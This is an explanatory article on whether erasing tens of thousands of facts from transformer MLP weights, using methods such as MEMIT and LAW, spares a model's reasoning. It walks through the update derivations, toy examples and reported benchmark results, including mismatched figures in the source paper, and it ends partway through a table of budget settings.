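# Whether erasing thousands of facts from MLP weights leaves a language model's reasoning intact

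## What is meant by facts, reasoning and separable parts of a transformer?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, a 2017 design that stacks dozens of near-identical blocks. Training gives such a model at least two kinds of ability. It can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so the association must be stored somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can also work out that a is greater than c when told that a is greater than b and b is greater than c, a task where no stored fact about a, b or c would help.

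Developers sometimes want to remove facts from a finished model because the facts are private, harmful or copyrighted, and retraining from scratch costs too much. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* that they erased tens of thousands of facts with little loss on reasoning tests. Other researchers who changed facts in bulk found that their models lost general ability, in some cases completely. The two groups did not always change or measure the same things, and much of the disagreement depends on what "fact", "reasoning" and "separable" mean.

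### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer turns every token of the prompt into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and carries that vector up through the blocks. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer), and each of them adds its output to the vector:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^l$ is a token's vector after block $l$, $a^l$ the attention output and $m^l$ the MLP output. Attention computes a token's update from the vectors of the tokens before it, and it is the only place where information moves from one token to another. The MLP layer works on each token by itself:

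$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x)$$

The input matrix $W_{in}$ widens the vector, typically fourfold. The function $\sigma$ then suppresses most negative entries, and the output matrix $W_{out}$ returns the result to the original width. Llama and many other newer models add a third matrix that acts as a gate. In the standard layout, the MLP layers hold two thirds of a block's weights.

It was unclear what the MLP weights do until Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the MLP layer as a lookup table. In this view, each row of the input matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of the output matrix is a value that the layer adds when the key responds. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and asked graduate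 students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to fragments ending in a time range, and another to text about television shows.

These are patterns in text, though, and not facts like the location of the Space Needle. A lookup also returns a combination of many entries. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the top predictions of the individual values that went into it.

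The editing methods use a somewhat different version of the idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole output matrix $W_{out}$ as one linear memory. The key $k$ is the complete vector that enters $W_{out}$, the value $v$ is the complete vector that comes out, and the matrix stores the pair if $W_{out}k \approx v$. A fact is then a relation between an input direction and an output. It isn't located in any particular neuron or row, and the same weights help store a great many facts.

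*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" to show how attention and MLP layers together recall a fact. Attention in the early blocks gathers the name into the vector of its last token, the only token of the name that can attend to all the others. The early MLP layers add many things associated with Beats Music to that vector, most of them irrelevant to the question. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the final token of the prompt. In the upper blocks, attention at the final token then reads the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched vector, and the model outputs "Apple".

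To check the sequence, Geva and colleagues cut attention links in two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each. Cutting the links from the final token to the subject in the middle and upper blocks lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They also found that the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that do the extracting often encode facts in their own weights, so facts are not stored only in the MLP layers.

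Researchers edit the middle MLP layers because of an experiment known as causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It takes three runs of the same prompt:

1. The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the experimenters record every internal vector.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" at the input, so that the model will probably miss "Seattle".
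3. They add the noise again but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Averaged across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6. The group concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of a subject and return its properties. They then built ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by changing the output matrix of one such layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts and several layers at once. Most of the work on mass erasure derives from the resulting method, MEMIT.

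### Editing facts and washing them out

In this literature a fact is narrowly defined as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A model "knows" the triple if it supplies the object when a prompt gives the subject and relation. Triples run in one direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover knowledge in running text that does not break up into triples.

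Knowledge editing changes the object of a triple, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. Researchers usually check whether the new answer appears, whether it survives a rewording of the prompt, and whether facts about similar subjects stay the same. None of these checks tests reasoning, so an editing method can score very well on all three even if it damages reasoning.

Knowledge washing, unlike editing, removes a fact without putting a new object in its place. Where a model used to complete "James Gobbo resides in" with "Toorak", Wang and colleagues want the washed model to give a random or empty answer. An editing method can still be used for washing if the new object is the special marker that ends a text. Wang and colleagues object that this adds new associations to a model of finite capacity when the aim is to remove some. Their own method, LAW (Large Scale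 Washing), nevertheless starts from such an edit, made with MEMIT, and then optimises it further to disrupt the old outputs.

Anyone changing thousands of facts also has to choose between batch and sequential editing. Batch editing computes one joint weight update for all the facts. Sequential editing updates the same model repeatedly, with a single fact or a smaller batch each time, so each update after the first starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, could edit 4,096 facts in one update, in four updates of 1,024 facts each, or in 4,096 updates of one fact each.

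The schedule can matter a great deal, and it explains part of the conflict between later results. Meng and colleagues put 10,000 facts into GPT-J. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT inserted the facts in a single batch, and 0.9% after ROME inserted them one at a time. This comparison changes the method as well as the schedule, so the difference can't be attributed to the schedule alone. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tests MEMIT on different schedules and finds that it works best with all the edits in one batch and gets sharply worse as the batches shrink.

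One large batch of edits is sometimes worse than several smaller ones. Yoon and colleagues edited a single layer of Llama-3-8B and found that four batches of 1,024 inserted the new facts most successfully and one batch of 4,096 least successfully, though larger batches disturbed neighbouring facts less. Experimenters now tend to test joint and sequential editing separately. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), for example, covers joint batches of up to 10,000 edits and sequences of up to 5,000.

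### Reasoning with and without recall

Wang and colleagues define reasoning ability as the capacity to perform tasks that "do not rely on prior domain knowledge", such as solving mathematical problems and answering questions about a supplied text. The definition suits their purpose because the prompt for such a task contains everything the model needs, so washing facts from the model should, by design, not affect its performance.

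Much of what people call reasoning also depends on recalled facts. To answer "Is the Space Needle north of the Golden Gate Bridge?", a model must recall two locations and then compare them. If washing has removed the Seattle triple, the model will fail or guess, and we can't infer from the failure whether it can still compare locations. A fair test would supply both locations in the prompt. That would make the question open-book, meaning that its answer is in the supplied text, rather than closed-book, meaning that the model must answer from its weights alone.

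*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines retrieval as recalling information with little or no change, and reasoning as composing or transforming it, for instance by inference, calculation or comparison. Most tasks need both, so the paper describes a continuum between them. Even tasks that look like pure reasoning seem to need some retrieval. A word problem about apples needs no domain knowledge in the usual sense, but a model that had lost the multiplication table or the meaning of "dozen" would fail it.

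Six benchmarks carry most of the evidence on erasure and reasoning, and they sit at different points on that continuum.

| Benchmark | Task | Recall it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a story passage, using more than the final sentence | Little; the clues are in the passage |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | Common sense about ordinary events |
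| ARC-Easy | Answer multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level | Science facts |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school arithmetic word problems in several steps | Arithmetic and everyday vocabulary |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Heavy, with some calculation and inference |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions, often closed-book | Almost nothing else, when closed-book |

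Wang and colleagues average the first three rows into their main reasoning score, but ARC-Easy fits badly with their own definition. ARC's creators put the questions that simple retrieval and word-association programs got wrong into a separate Challenge set, and ARC-Easy contains the rest. A lower ARC-Easy score after washing might mean that the model lost science facts. LAMBADA requires little outside knowledge, but the model only has to supply one word, so it could keep a good score while losing the ability to work through a five-step argument. GSM8K comes closest to testing that ability.

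### Three strengths of the separability hypothesis

The idea that facts and reasoning can come apart inside a transformer covers at least three claims, from weak to strong:

1. Selective erasure: some change to the weights removes a given set of facts and spares reasoning.
2. Separate directions: the two abilities use largely different directions within the same weight matrices, meaning that the keys they send into a matrix are close to perpendicular.
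3. Separate locations: the two abilities sit in different layers or modules.

Wang and colleagues defend selective erasure. They reject a clean separation of knowledge and reasoning by location, at least for MLP layers, because they observe that changing these layers also affects reasoning scores. They only speculate about a separation by direction, suggesting that some keys and values may serve knowledge, others reasoning, and some both.

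A toy memory with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show that selective erasure does not require separate locations. Suppose its matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that a fact uses the key $(1,0)$ while a reasoning step uses the key $(0,1)$. The matrix returns $(3,0)$ for the fact and $(0,5)$ for the reasoning step. Replace the 3 with 0, and the fact's output vanishes while the reasoning step still gets $(0,5)$. Both abilities lived in one matrix in one layer, so separate locations is false here, and the erasure was perfect.

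That case was easy because the keys were perpendicular. Let the reasoning step use $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, which overlaps with the fact's key. Its output is now $(1.8, 4)$, and replacing the 3 with 0 would spoil it, leaving $(0,4)$. A cleverer change still works:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2.25 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix returns zero for the fact and exactly $(1.8, 4)$ for the reasoning step. But the output for another ability, whose key $(0,1)$ was left out of the calculation, has changed from $(0,5)$ to $(2.25,5)$. Erasing the fact was still possible despite its overlap with reasoning, but the overlap caused damage to an input outside the test. A real model has far more keys than anyone can list, so this entanglement is the main reason to ask which abilities the experimenters measured.

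The three claims also need different evidence. Selective erasure is the claim that a suitable change exists. One clean success establishes it for the facts and tests involved, whereas a damaging edit shows only that a particular method failed to find such a change. A clean success is very weak evidence for separate locations, and people have drawn the wrong conclusion from editing experiments on this point. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing with ROME edits on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. At every tested layer except the last, edits achieved on average over 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised that to 94.8%. An edit can therefore override a fact by changing a layer where tracing does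 not locate it, so a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

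## How are thousands of facts erased from MLP weights at once?

To erase facts in bulk, a method adds a single matrix, $\Delta$, to the original output matrix $W_0$ of an MLP layer, making it $W_0 + \Delta$. A good $\Delta$ changes the layer's output for the keys of the unwanted facts and almost nothing else. MEMIT computes $\Delta$ from a formula, and LAW finds it by numerical search.

### The output matrix as a least-squares fit

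Suppose the layer stores $n$ key-value pairs. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. Each key has $d$ entries, where $d$ is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. A matrix of fixed size can't return exactly the right value for an unlimited number of keys, so Meng and colleagues suppose that training has found the best compromise, the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

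$$W_0 = \arg\min_W \|WK - V\|^2$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equation, in which $K^T$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped:

$$W_0KK^T = VK^T$$

The most important part of the derivation is the $d \times d$ matrix $KK^T$, which measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction of the input space.

The supposition about training looks doubtful, because training reduces the error in predicting the next token and nobody gives the layer a list of values to fit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the same formula to a different family of models, still states the supposition as an assumption. But the update can be derived without it. If $V$ means whatever the layer returns now, so that $V = W_0K$, the normal equation holds automatically. In *Efficient Knowledge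 Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) write MEMIT's objective in this form, with a penalty on any departure from $W_0K$, and arrive at the same update. MEMIT therefore protects the layer's current behaviour, whether or not training stored facts there in the way the theory supposes.

### MEMIT's update

Let $K_e$ hold the keys of the facts to be edited and $V_e$ the values that the editor wants the layer to return for them. MEMIT picks the $\Delta$ that minimises

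$$\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \|(W_0+\Delta)K_e - V_e\|^2$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) calls the two terms preservation and memorisation. It notes that ROME, the single-fact method, makes memorisation a strict equality, whereas MEMIT only penalises the error. MEMIT can therefore leave a fact partly changed when changing it fully would disturb too much else.

The solution satisfies a normal equation for the old and new pairs together:

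$$(W_0+\Delta)(KK^T + K_eK_e^T) = VK^T + V_eK_e^T$$

Subtracting the original normal equation removes $W_0KK^T$ on the left and $VK^T$ on the right, which leaves

$$\Delta(KK^T + K_eK_e^T) = (V_e - W_0K_e)K_e^T$$

The bracket on the right is the residual, $R = V_e - W_0K_e$. It has one column per fact, and each column is the gap between the output the editor wants and the output the layer gives now. Multiplying both sides by an inverse matrix gives the update:

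$$\Delta = RK_e^T(KK^T + K_eK_e^T)^{-1}$$

The formula no longer contains $V$, and $K$ appears only in $KK^T$. This makes the method practical, because nobody can list the keys a layer has stored, but $KK^T$ can be estimated by running text through the model, collecting the keys that occur and averaging their products.

The formula is easier to read for a single fact with key $k$ and residual $r$. Define

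$$s = k^T(KK^T)^{-1}k$$

This number is large if $k$ points in a direction that the stored keys seldom use, and small if it points in a busy one. A little algebra then shows that MEMIT changes the layer's output for $k$ by

$$\Delta k = \frac{s}{1+s}\,r$$

A fact receives nearly all of the intended change if its key is unusual, but very little if its key resembles most others.

Meng and colleagues replace $KK^T$ with an average over sampled keys multiplied by a constant, $\lambda$. A sum over $n$ keys is $n$ times their average, so $\lambda$ acts as the number of old keys the layer is assumed to hold. They set it to 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising it better preserved unrelated facts and fluency, but fewer edits succeeded, and the combined score peaked at a $\lambda$ of around 10,000. When Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to erase facts, they chose values from 20,000 to 100,000, with 100,000 for their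 largest set of facts. They report that these settings erased the facts well and mostly preserved reasoning scores, which suggests that they considered those scores when choosing $\lambda$.

### Turning the editor into an eraser

The formula requires $V_e$, and the right value for a new answer isn't obvious because it is a vector of thousands of numbers in the middle of the network. Meng and colleagues find it by gradient descent. For each fact, they add a vector $\delta$ to the model's internal vector at the last token of the subject, in the highest layer they plan to edit. They adjust $\delta$ until the model gives the new object a high probability. They average over copies of the prompt with random text in front, so that the result doesn't depend on one context. On GPT-J they take 25 steps and keep $\delta$ less than three quarters the length of the vector it modifies. For 10,000 facts,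 the search took about six and a half hours and the matrix updates took less than one hour.

For washing, the editor runs the same search with the end-of-text marker as the new object of every fact. The formula for $\Delta$ stays the same, but each column of $R$ is now the change needed to make the model stop where it used to give the old object.

MEMIT divides the push among several layers so that no single matrix has to change drastically. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. With $h^L$ for the current vector at the last edited layer $L$, and $z = h^L + \delta$ for the target, layer $l$ receives the residual

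$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

The denominator counts the layers still to be edited, including the current one, so layer 3 is assigned a sixth of the gap. The editor updates that layer, runs the model again to measure the remaining gap, and assigns a fifth of it to layer 4. Layer 8 is assigned whatever is left. The editor also measures the keys again each time, because changing one layer alters the inputs to all the layers above it. If each update closed exactly its assigned share of the gap, each layer would contribute a sixth of the total.

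Splitting the change evenly across layers may work poorly. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted each layer's share on its own in three models and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. At the first edited layer, it rose by less than 0.1, whereas a vector computed specifically for that layer raised it by nearly 1. Some of this gap is expected, because each layer receives only a fraction of the full change. But the shared vector also differed more in direction from the layer-specific one in layers further from the top, so the earlier layers were partly pushed in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the weights, which rises with the distance from the last layer and the number of facts in the batch. The limit therefore allows more error when tens of thousands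 of facts are erased in one batch, although, as they acknowledge, the actual error may not rise with it.

### From MEMIT to LAW

Deleting a fact ought to be simpler than replacing it. The keys of the unwanted facts, $K_w$, are already among the columns of $K$, so Wang and colleagues begin with the idea of refitting the matrix without them. Let $K_2$ and $V_2$ be the keys and values that remain. The ideal update would be

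$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta}\|(W_0+\Delta)K_2 - V_2\|^2$$

This has a closed-form solution, but nobody knows $V_2$, the values that would have produced $W_0$ during training. $W_0$ alone does not determine them.

Using the layer's current outputs for $V_2$ was harmless in MEMIT, but here the refit would erase nothing, because if $V_2 = W_0K_2$, then $\Delta = 0$ fits perfectly. Removing a point from a least-squares fit changes the fit only to the extent that the fit had missed that point, so a well-stored fact would stay in the weights after being removed from the fit.

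Wang and colleagues therefore add a term that attacks the facts directly, with a constant $\gamma$ to set its weight:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 - \gamma\,\|(W_0+\Delta)K_w - V_w\|^2$$

Thanks to the normal equation, the first term equals $\|\Delta K\|^2$ plus a constant. In the second, they approximate the unknown values $V_w$ by the current outputs $W_0K_w$, which turns it into $\|\Delta K_w\|^2$. The objective becomes

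$$\min_{\Delta}\;\|\Delta K\|^2 - \gamma\,\|\Delta K_w\|^2$$

They remark that the two terms may be hard to balance, and in fact no value of $\gamma$ makes a moderate update the single best choice. Doubling $\Delta$ multiplies both terms by four. If $\gamma$ is small, no $\Delta$ brings the total below zero, so the best choice is to change nothing. If $\gamma$ is large enough for some $\Delta$ to bring the total below zero, scaling up that $\Delta$ lowers the total further, without limit.

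LAW avoids the problem by fixing a budget, $\beta$, for the disturbance to ordinary inputs:

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\|\Delta K_w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta$$

LAW searches for the update that changes the outputs for unwanted facts the most while keeping changes to the outputs for general text within a set limit. Editing involves a similar trade-off, and in their KnowledgeSmith framework, Luo, Zhou and colleagues formulate editing and unlearning as versions of one constrained optimisation problem.

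MEMIT pushes an output towards a chosen target, whereas the LAW objective rewards any large change in it. In one example from Wang and colleagues' tests, the right answer was Norway. The MEMIT model still answered "Norway", but the LAW model answered "Denmark". On a question about a fictional universe, the MEMIT model produced the end-of-text marker and the LAW model produced "None".

### The budget in two dimensions

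A layer with two-entry keys shows what the budget buys. Suppose that

$$KK^T = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary text uses the first direction a great deal and the second very little. To keep the arithmetic short, let the layer return a single number, so that $\Delta$ is one row, $(a, b)$. The disturbance to ordinary text is then

$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = \Delta KK^T\Delta^T = 100a^2 + b^2$$

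Allow a budget of 1 on this quantity. Since $\|K\|^2$ is $100 + 1 = 101$, that corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.01.

If a fact's key is $(0,1)$, in the rarely used direction, the update changes its output by $b$. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ uses the whole budget and disrupts the fact with squared size 1. If the key is instead $(1,0)$, in the common direction, the update changes the output by $a$. The budget caps $a$ at 0.1, so the squared disruption is at most 0.01, a hundredth as much for the same disturbance to ordinary text.

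Most keys would lie between the two. For $(0.8, 0.6)$ the largest squared disruption is $0.64/100 + 0.36$, or about 0.37, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller, rarely used component. In general, the largest squared disruption for one fact is the budget multiplied by $s$, which also determines how much of a requested change MEMIT makes. With this $KK^T$, MEMIT would make half of the requested change to the fact at $(0,1)$ and about 1% of the change to the fact at $(1,0)$.

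Both methods therefore depend on facts having keys that ordinary text seldom produces. That is plausible for the residence of James Gobbo, whose name appears in few documents, but less so for a fact about France. Keys with 6,400 entries also allow at most 6,400 mutually perpendicular directions, and Wang and colleagues erased a set containing 26,896 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned. Many of those facts' keys must therefore overlap with one another, and probably with the keys of unrelated text.

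### Searching for the update

LAW finds its $\Delta$ by numerical optimisation. The problem is non-convex because it maximises a quantity that curves upwards, and Wang and colleagues found the result very sensitive to where the search begins. When they started from small random numbers on GPT-2 XL, with $\beta$ at 0.2, the model still answered 88% of the targeted facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and 92% of those from CounterFact, a dataset built for testing edits. Starting from MEMIT's end-of-text update with the same $\beta$ cut those figures to 0.1% and 13%.

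They suspect that a random start gets stuck in a poor local optimum. The objective as written has no such optima, though a search can stall for a long time on its flat stretches. It does have other features that make the starting point important:

- The true maximum is a bad eraser. In the two-dimensional example, suppose both facts are to go. The total disruption is $a^2 + b^2$, and the way to maximise it is to spend everything on $b$, which leaves the fact at $(1,0)$ untouched. At full size, too, the exact solution generally puts the whole budget into one input direction, the one where the unwanted keys stand out most from ordinary text.
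- The objective is blind to sign. $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ score the same and cost the same, but if one pushes the model away from "Toorak", the other may push it towards "Toorak".

MEMIT's update includes a change for each fact that moves the model toward outputting the end-of-text marker, and so away from the old answer. A search that starts from this update and stops early can keep those properties, although the objective doesn't require it to.

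MEMIT's update also sets the budget. Wang and colleagues measure how much it disturbs ordinary text in a given layer,

$$\beta_0 = \frac{\|\Delta_0K\|^2}{\|K\|^2}$$

where $\Delta_0$ is MEMIT's update, and then allow $\beta = 1.1\beta_0$. Because the measure is squared, typical outputs may move about 5% further than under MEMIT. Merely scaling up MEMIT's update to fill the budget would add 10% to $\|\Delta K_w\|^2$, so any larger gain has to come from changing its direction. They also tried fixed budgets such as 0.1 and 0.2, which ignore the differences between layers. (A $\beta$ of 0.1 does not mean that outputs change by a tenth, because the ratio compares a change in the layer's outputs with the size of its inputs.) A looser budget erases more facts and costs more on reasoning tests, but the optimisation itself never consults such a test.

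LAW updates the layers from the bottom up, as MEMIT does. Before each update, Wang and colleagues question the model again and drop from $K_w$ every fact it no longer produces, so that the update targets only the facts that remain. On their largest set, GPT-2 XL still answered 19% of the targeted facts with this step and 24% without it, and its reasoning scores were slightly lower with the step. Later updates no longer target a fact that was dropped early, so one of them could in principle bring it back.

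The two methods also take their keys from different tokens. MEMIT uses the last token of the subject, where the effect in causal tracing was strongest. For LAW, Wang and colleagues describe using the last token of the prompt, which in "ChatGPT is developed by" is the word "by". In the middle layers, the vector at that token may encode more about the relation than about ChatGPT. If so, the keys for many "is developed by" facts would be similar, and an update that disrupts one would tend to disrupt the rest, including facts nobody wanted to remove.

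### What the budget protects

LAW protects reasoning only through $KK^T$, which it estimates from 100,000 examples in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the original sample has about 44 million keys per layer, which take 36 hours to collect for GPT-J on one graphics processor. They show that far fewer are enough for editing. The inverse in MEMIT's formula exists once the sample and the edits together contain $d$ independent keys. On GPT-J, a sample of twice that number, about 32,000, gave edits nearly as good as the full sample did. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum for reliable results, which is still under 0.3% of the original sample. They scored the edits on the new answers, rewordings and neighbouring facts, but did not test whether a model edited with the smaller sample keeps its other abilities.

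For reasoning, the kind of text in the sample is a more serious concern than the amount. The budget has no term for reasoning, so it protects a reasoning step only as far as the keys in that step resemble those that Wikipedia prose produces. In the two-dimensional layer, some step in long arithmetic might use the key $(0,1)$, which encyclopedia articles rarely use. The update $(0,1)$ would stay within the budget but change the output of the arithmetic step exactly as much as it changes the fact. A step that occurs in Wikipedia only rarely can also be disrupted, because the budget adds up the disturbance over all the sampled text, and a few badly affected tokens add little to the total. On this account, the budget should protect the completion of ordinary prose better than the solving of a word problem in several steps.

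Wang and colleagues ran into a possibly related difficulty when they adapted MEMIT to Llama-2-7B. MEMIT's editing success never rose above 0.75, compared with more than 0.96 on the GPT models. The possible causes they list include the choice of layers, the value of $\lambda$, and a mismatch between WikiText and Llama's training data.

The algebra does not require $KK^T$ to be computed from Wikipedia text. Adding worked arithmetic or computer code to the sample would bring those keys under the budget, but would make it harder to erase any fact whose key overlaps with them. It would also partly defeat the aim of Wang and colleagues, who criticise earlier unlearning methods for needing data from the tasks to be preserved, because a developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all of those tasks in advance.

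## What happened to reasoning scores after large-scale washing?

Wang and colleagues used LAW to wash tens of thousands of facts from GPT2-XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters). Between 14% and 19% of the facts survived, and the average score on three reasoning benchmarks fell by two to three percentage points. The interpretation of these results depends on whether the benchmarks measured reasoning and whether the facts were really gone.

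### The facts, the scores and the rival methods

Two of the three sets of facts already existed. These were zsRE, with 19,086 facts, and CounterFact, with 20,877 after conflicting facts were removed. Wang and colleagues built the third, Wiki-Latest, because they wanted a larger set. They extracted triples from a Wikipedia dump, had GPT-3.5 rewrite a million of them as sentences, and kept the 332,036 that were valid.

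Washing can only remove facts that a model already has, so each model first received the beginning of the sentence for each fact and generated ten tokens. A fact counted as known if the correct object appeared in those tokens. GPT2-XL completed 26,896 of the Wiki-Latest facts (8%) and GPT-J completed 40,182 (12%). For zsRE the counts were 1,212 and 1,951, and for CounterFact 3,680 and 5,702. The washing targeted only these known facts, so every model starts at 100%, and its score afterwards is the share of them it can still complete.

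The reasoning average covers LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Wang and colleagues also ran GSM8K but left it out of the average because its scores were on a different scale.

They compared LAW with the end-of-text version of MEMIT and with five methods that train the model by gradient descent:

- FT trains on the factual sentences with the end-of-text marker in place of the object.
- ME-FT computes the training loss only on the object and mixes in unrelated sentences.
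- FT-UL runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at predicting the factual sentences.
- SeUL also reverses the training, but only on the words of the object.
- WOH (short for "Who's Harry Potter") first trains a second model harder on the unwanted facts, then moves the original model away from it.

### Scores after washing Wiki-Latest

| Method | GPT2-XL: facts left | GPT2-XL: reasoning average | GPT-J: facts left | GPT-J: reasoning average |
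|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 65.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.7% | 50.3% | 25.4% | 64.4% |
| LAW | 19.3% | 48.3% | 13.9% | 63.2% |
| FT | 4.5% | 33.1% | 1.6% | 48.7% |
| WOH | 46.7% | 29.1% | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| ME-FT | 0% | 19.8% | 0% | 17.2% |
| FT-UL | 0% | 16.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
| SeUL | 0% | 16.5% | 0.04% | 17.0% |

Reasoning scores fell with both methods, and they fell further with LAW, which erased more facts. In GPT2-XL, MEMIT erased about 18,900 facts and lowered the reasoning score by 0.8 points, while LAW erased about 21,700 and lowered it by 2.8. In GPT-J, MEMIT erased about 30,000 facts and lowered the score by 1.2 points, while LAW erased about 34,600 and lowered it by 2.3. In both models, LAW's additional drop was disproportionate to the number of extra facts it erased. Wang and colleagues don't report how far scores would fall if MEMIT's settings were loosened until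 it erased as much as LAW, so it remains unclear which method offers the better trade-off.

The gradient methods mostly wrecked the models. HellaSwag and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25%, and a model that produces nonsense scores zero on LAMBADA. A destroyed model therefore averages about 17% across the three. Three of the five methods left GPT2-XL at or near that level, and four left GPT-J there. These failures at least confirm that severe damage lowers these benchmark scores.

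These results are weaker evidence that gradient training can't erase facts cleanly. MEMIT and LAW both use a large sample of ordinary text to limit side effects, while FT-UL and SeUL used nothing comparable. ME-FT collapsed even though it used unrelated sentences, but Wang and colleagues ran it on Wiki-Latest with the settings for CounterFact, which had about a seventh as many facts to erase from GPT2-XL. Some of the gradient methods held up well on the smaller sets. After FT was used to wash CounterFact from GPT2-XL, 17.8% of the facts remained and the average score was 50.3%, both slightly better than MEMIT's 19.3% and 49.8%.

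### Figures that do not match

Wang and colleagues' main results list a reasoning average of 63.87% for GPT-J after Wiki-Latest, but the three scores in their appendix average 63.23%, the figure used above. GPT-J's average after CounterFact is also 63.87%, so somebody probably copied that number into the wrong place. The correction raises GPT-J's loss from 1.7 points to 2.4. The appendix may contain a second error, because GPT-J's ARC-Easy score is 59.51% after both washings. If that score belongs only to CounterFact, the corrected average is unreliable too.

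The smaller experiments on GPT-J also have inconsistent erasure figures. In the main results, LAW leaves 0% of the zsRE facts and 3.1% of the CounterFact facts. In the appendix it leaves 4.5% and 8.6%, but the reasoning scores are the same. An earlier version of the paper has the higher figures throughout. Wang and colleagues most likely updated the erasure figures after a new run and kept the old reasoning scores. If so, nobody has reported how the more thorough erasure affected GPT-J's reasoning. The corresponding differences for GPT2-XL are all below one percentage point and look like ordinary variation between runs.

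### How large is a loss of two or three points?

A destroyed model still averages about 17%, so GPT2-XL's score could fall by only about 34 points. Washing lowered it by 2.7 points, or 8% of that range. GPT-J's score fell by 2.4 of a possible 49 points, or 5%. On the same scale, MEMIT lowered each model's score by between 2% and 3%, while FT lowered GPT2-XL's by 52% and GPT-J's by 35%.

GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT2-XL and scored 14.5 points higher before any washing. LAW removed about a sixth of that advantage.

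Accuracy also misses some damage, since a model can become less confident in a right answer and still give it. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, reflects this loss of confidence. LAW raised perplexity on LAMBADA from 10.6 to 13.3 in GPT2-XL (25%) and from 4.1 to 4.8 in GPT-J (16%). On a thousand samples of educational web text, it raised the logarithm of perplexity from 2.66 to 2.75 in GPT2-XL and from 2.31 to 2.42 in GPT-J. Wang and colleagues say that LAW and MEMIT barely affect perplexity on this text. That is fair in comparison with SeUL, which raised the logarithm above 95 in both models. But GPT-J's rise of 0.11 is nearly a third of the 0.35 gap between the original models.

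### More washing, more damage

Wang and colleagues tested how LAW's effects on GPT2-XL changed with the budget, $\beta$. They set $\beta$ either as a multiple of MEMIT's disturbance, $\beta_0$, or as a fixed number.

| Budget | zsRE: facts left | zsRE: reasoning average | CounterFact: facts left | CounterFact: reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No washing | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 51.1% |
| $1.05\beta_0$ | 0.7% | 51.1% | 12.7% | 49.1% |
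| $1.1\beta_0$ | 0.5% | 51.1% | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| $1.2\beta_0$ | 0.1% | 50.9% | 9.7% | 47.7% |
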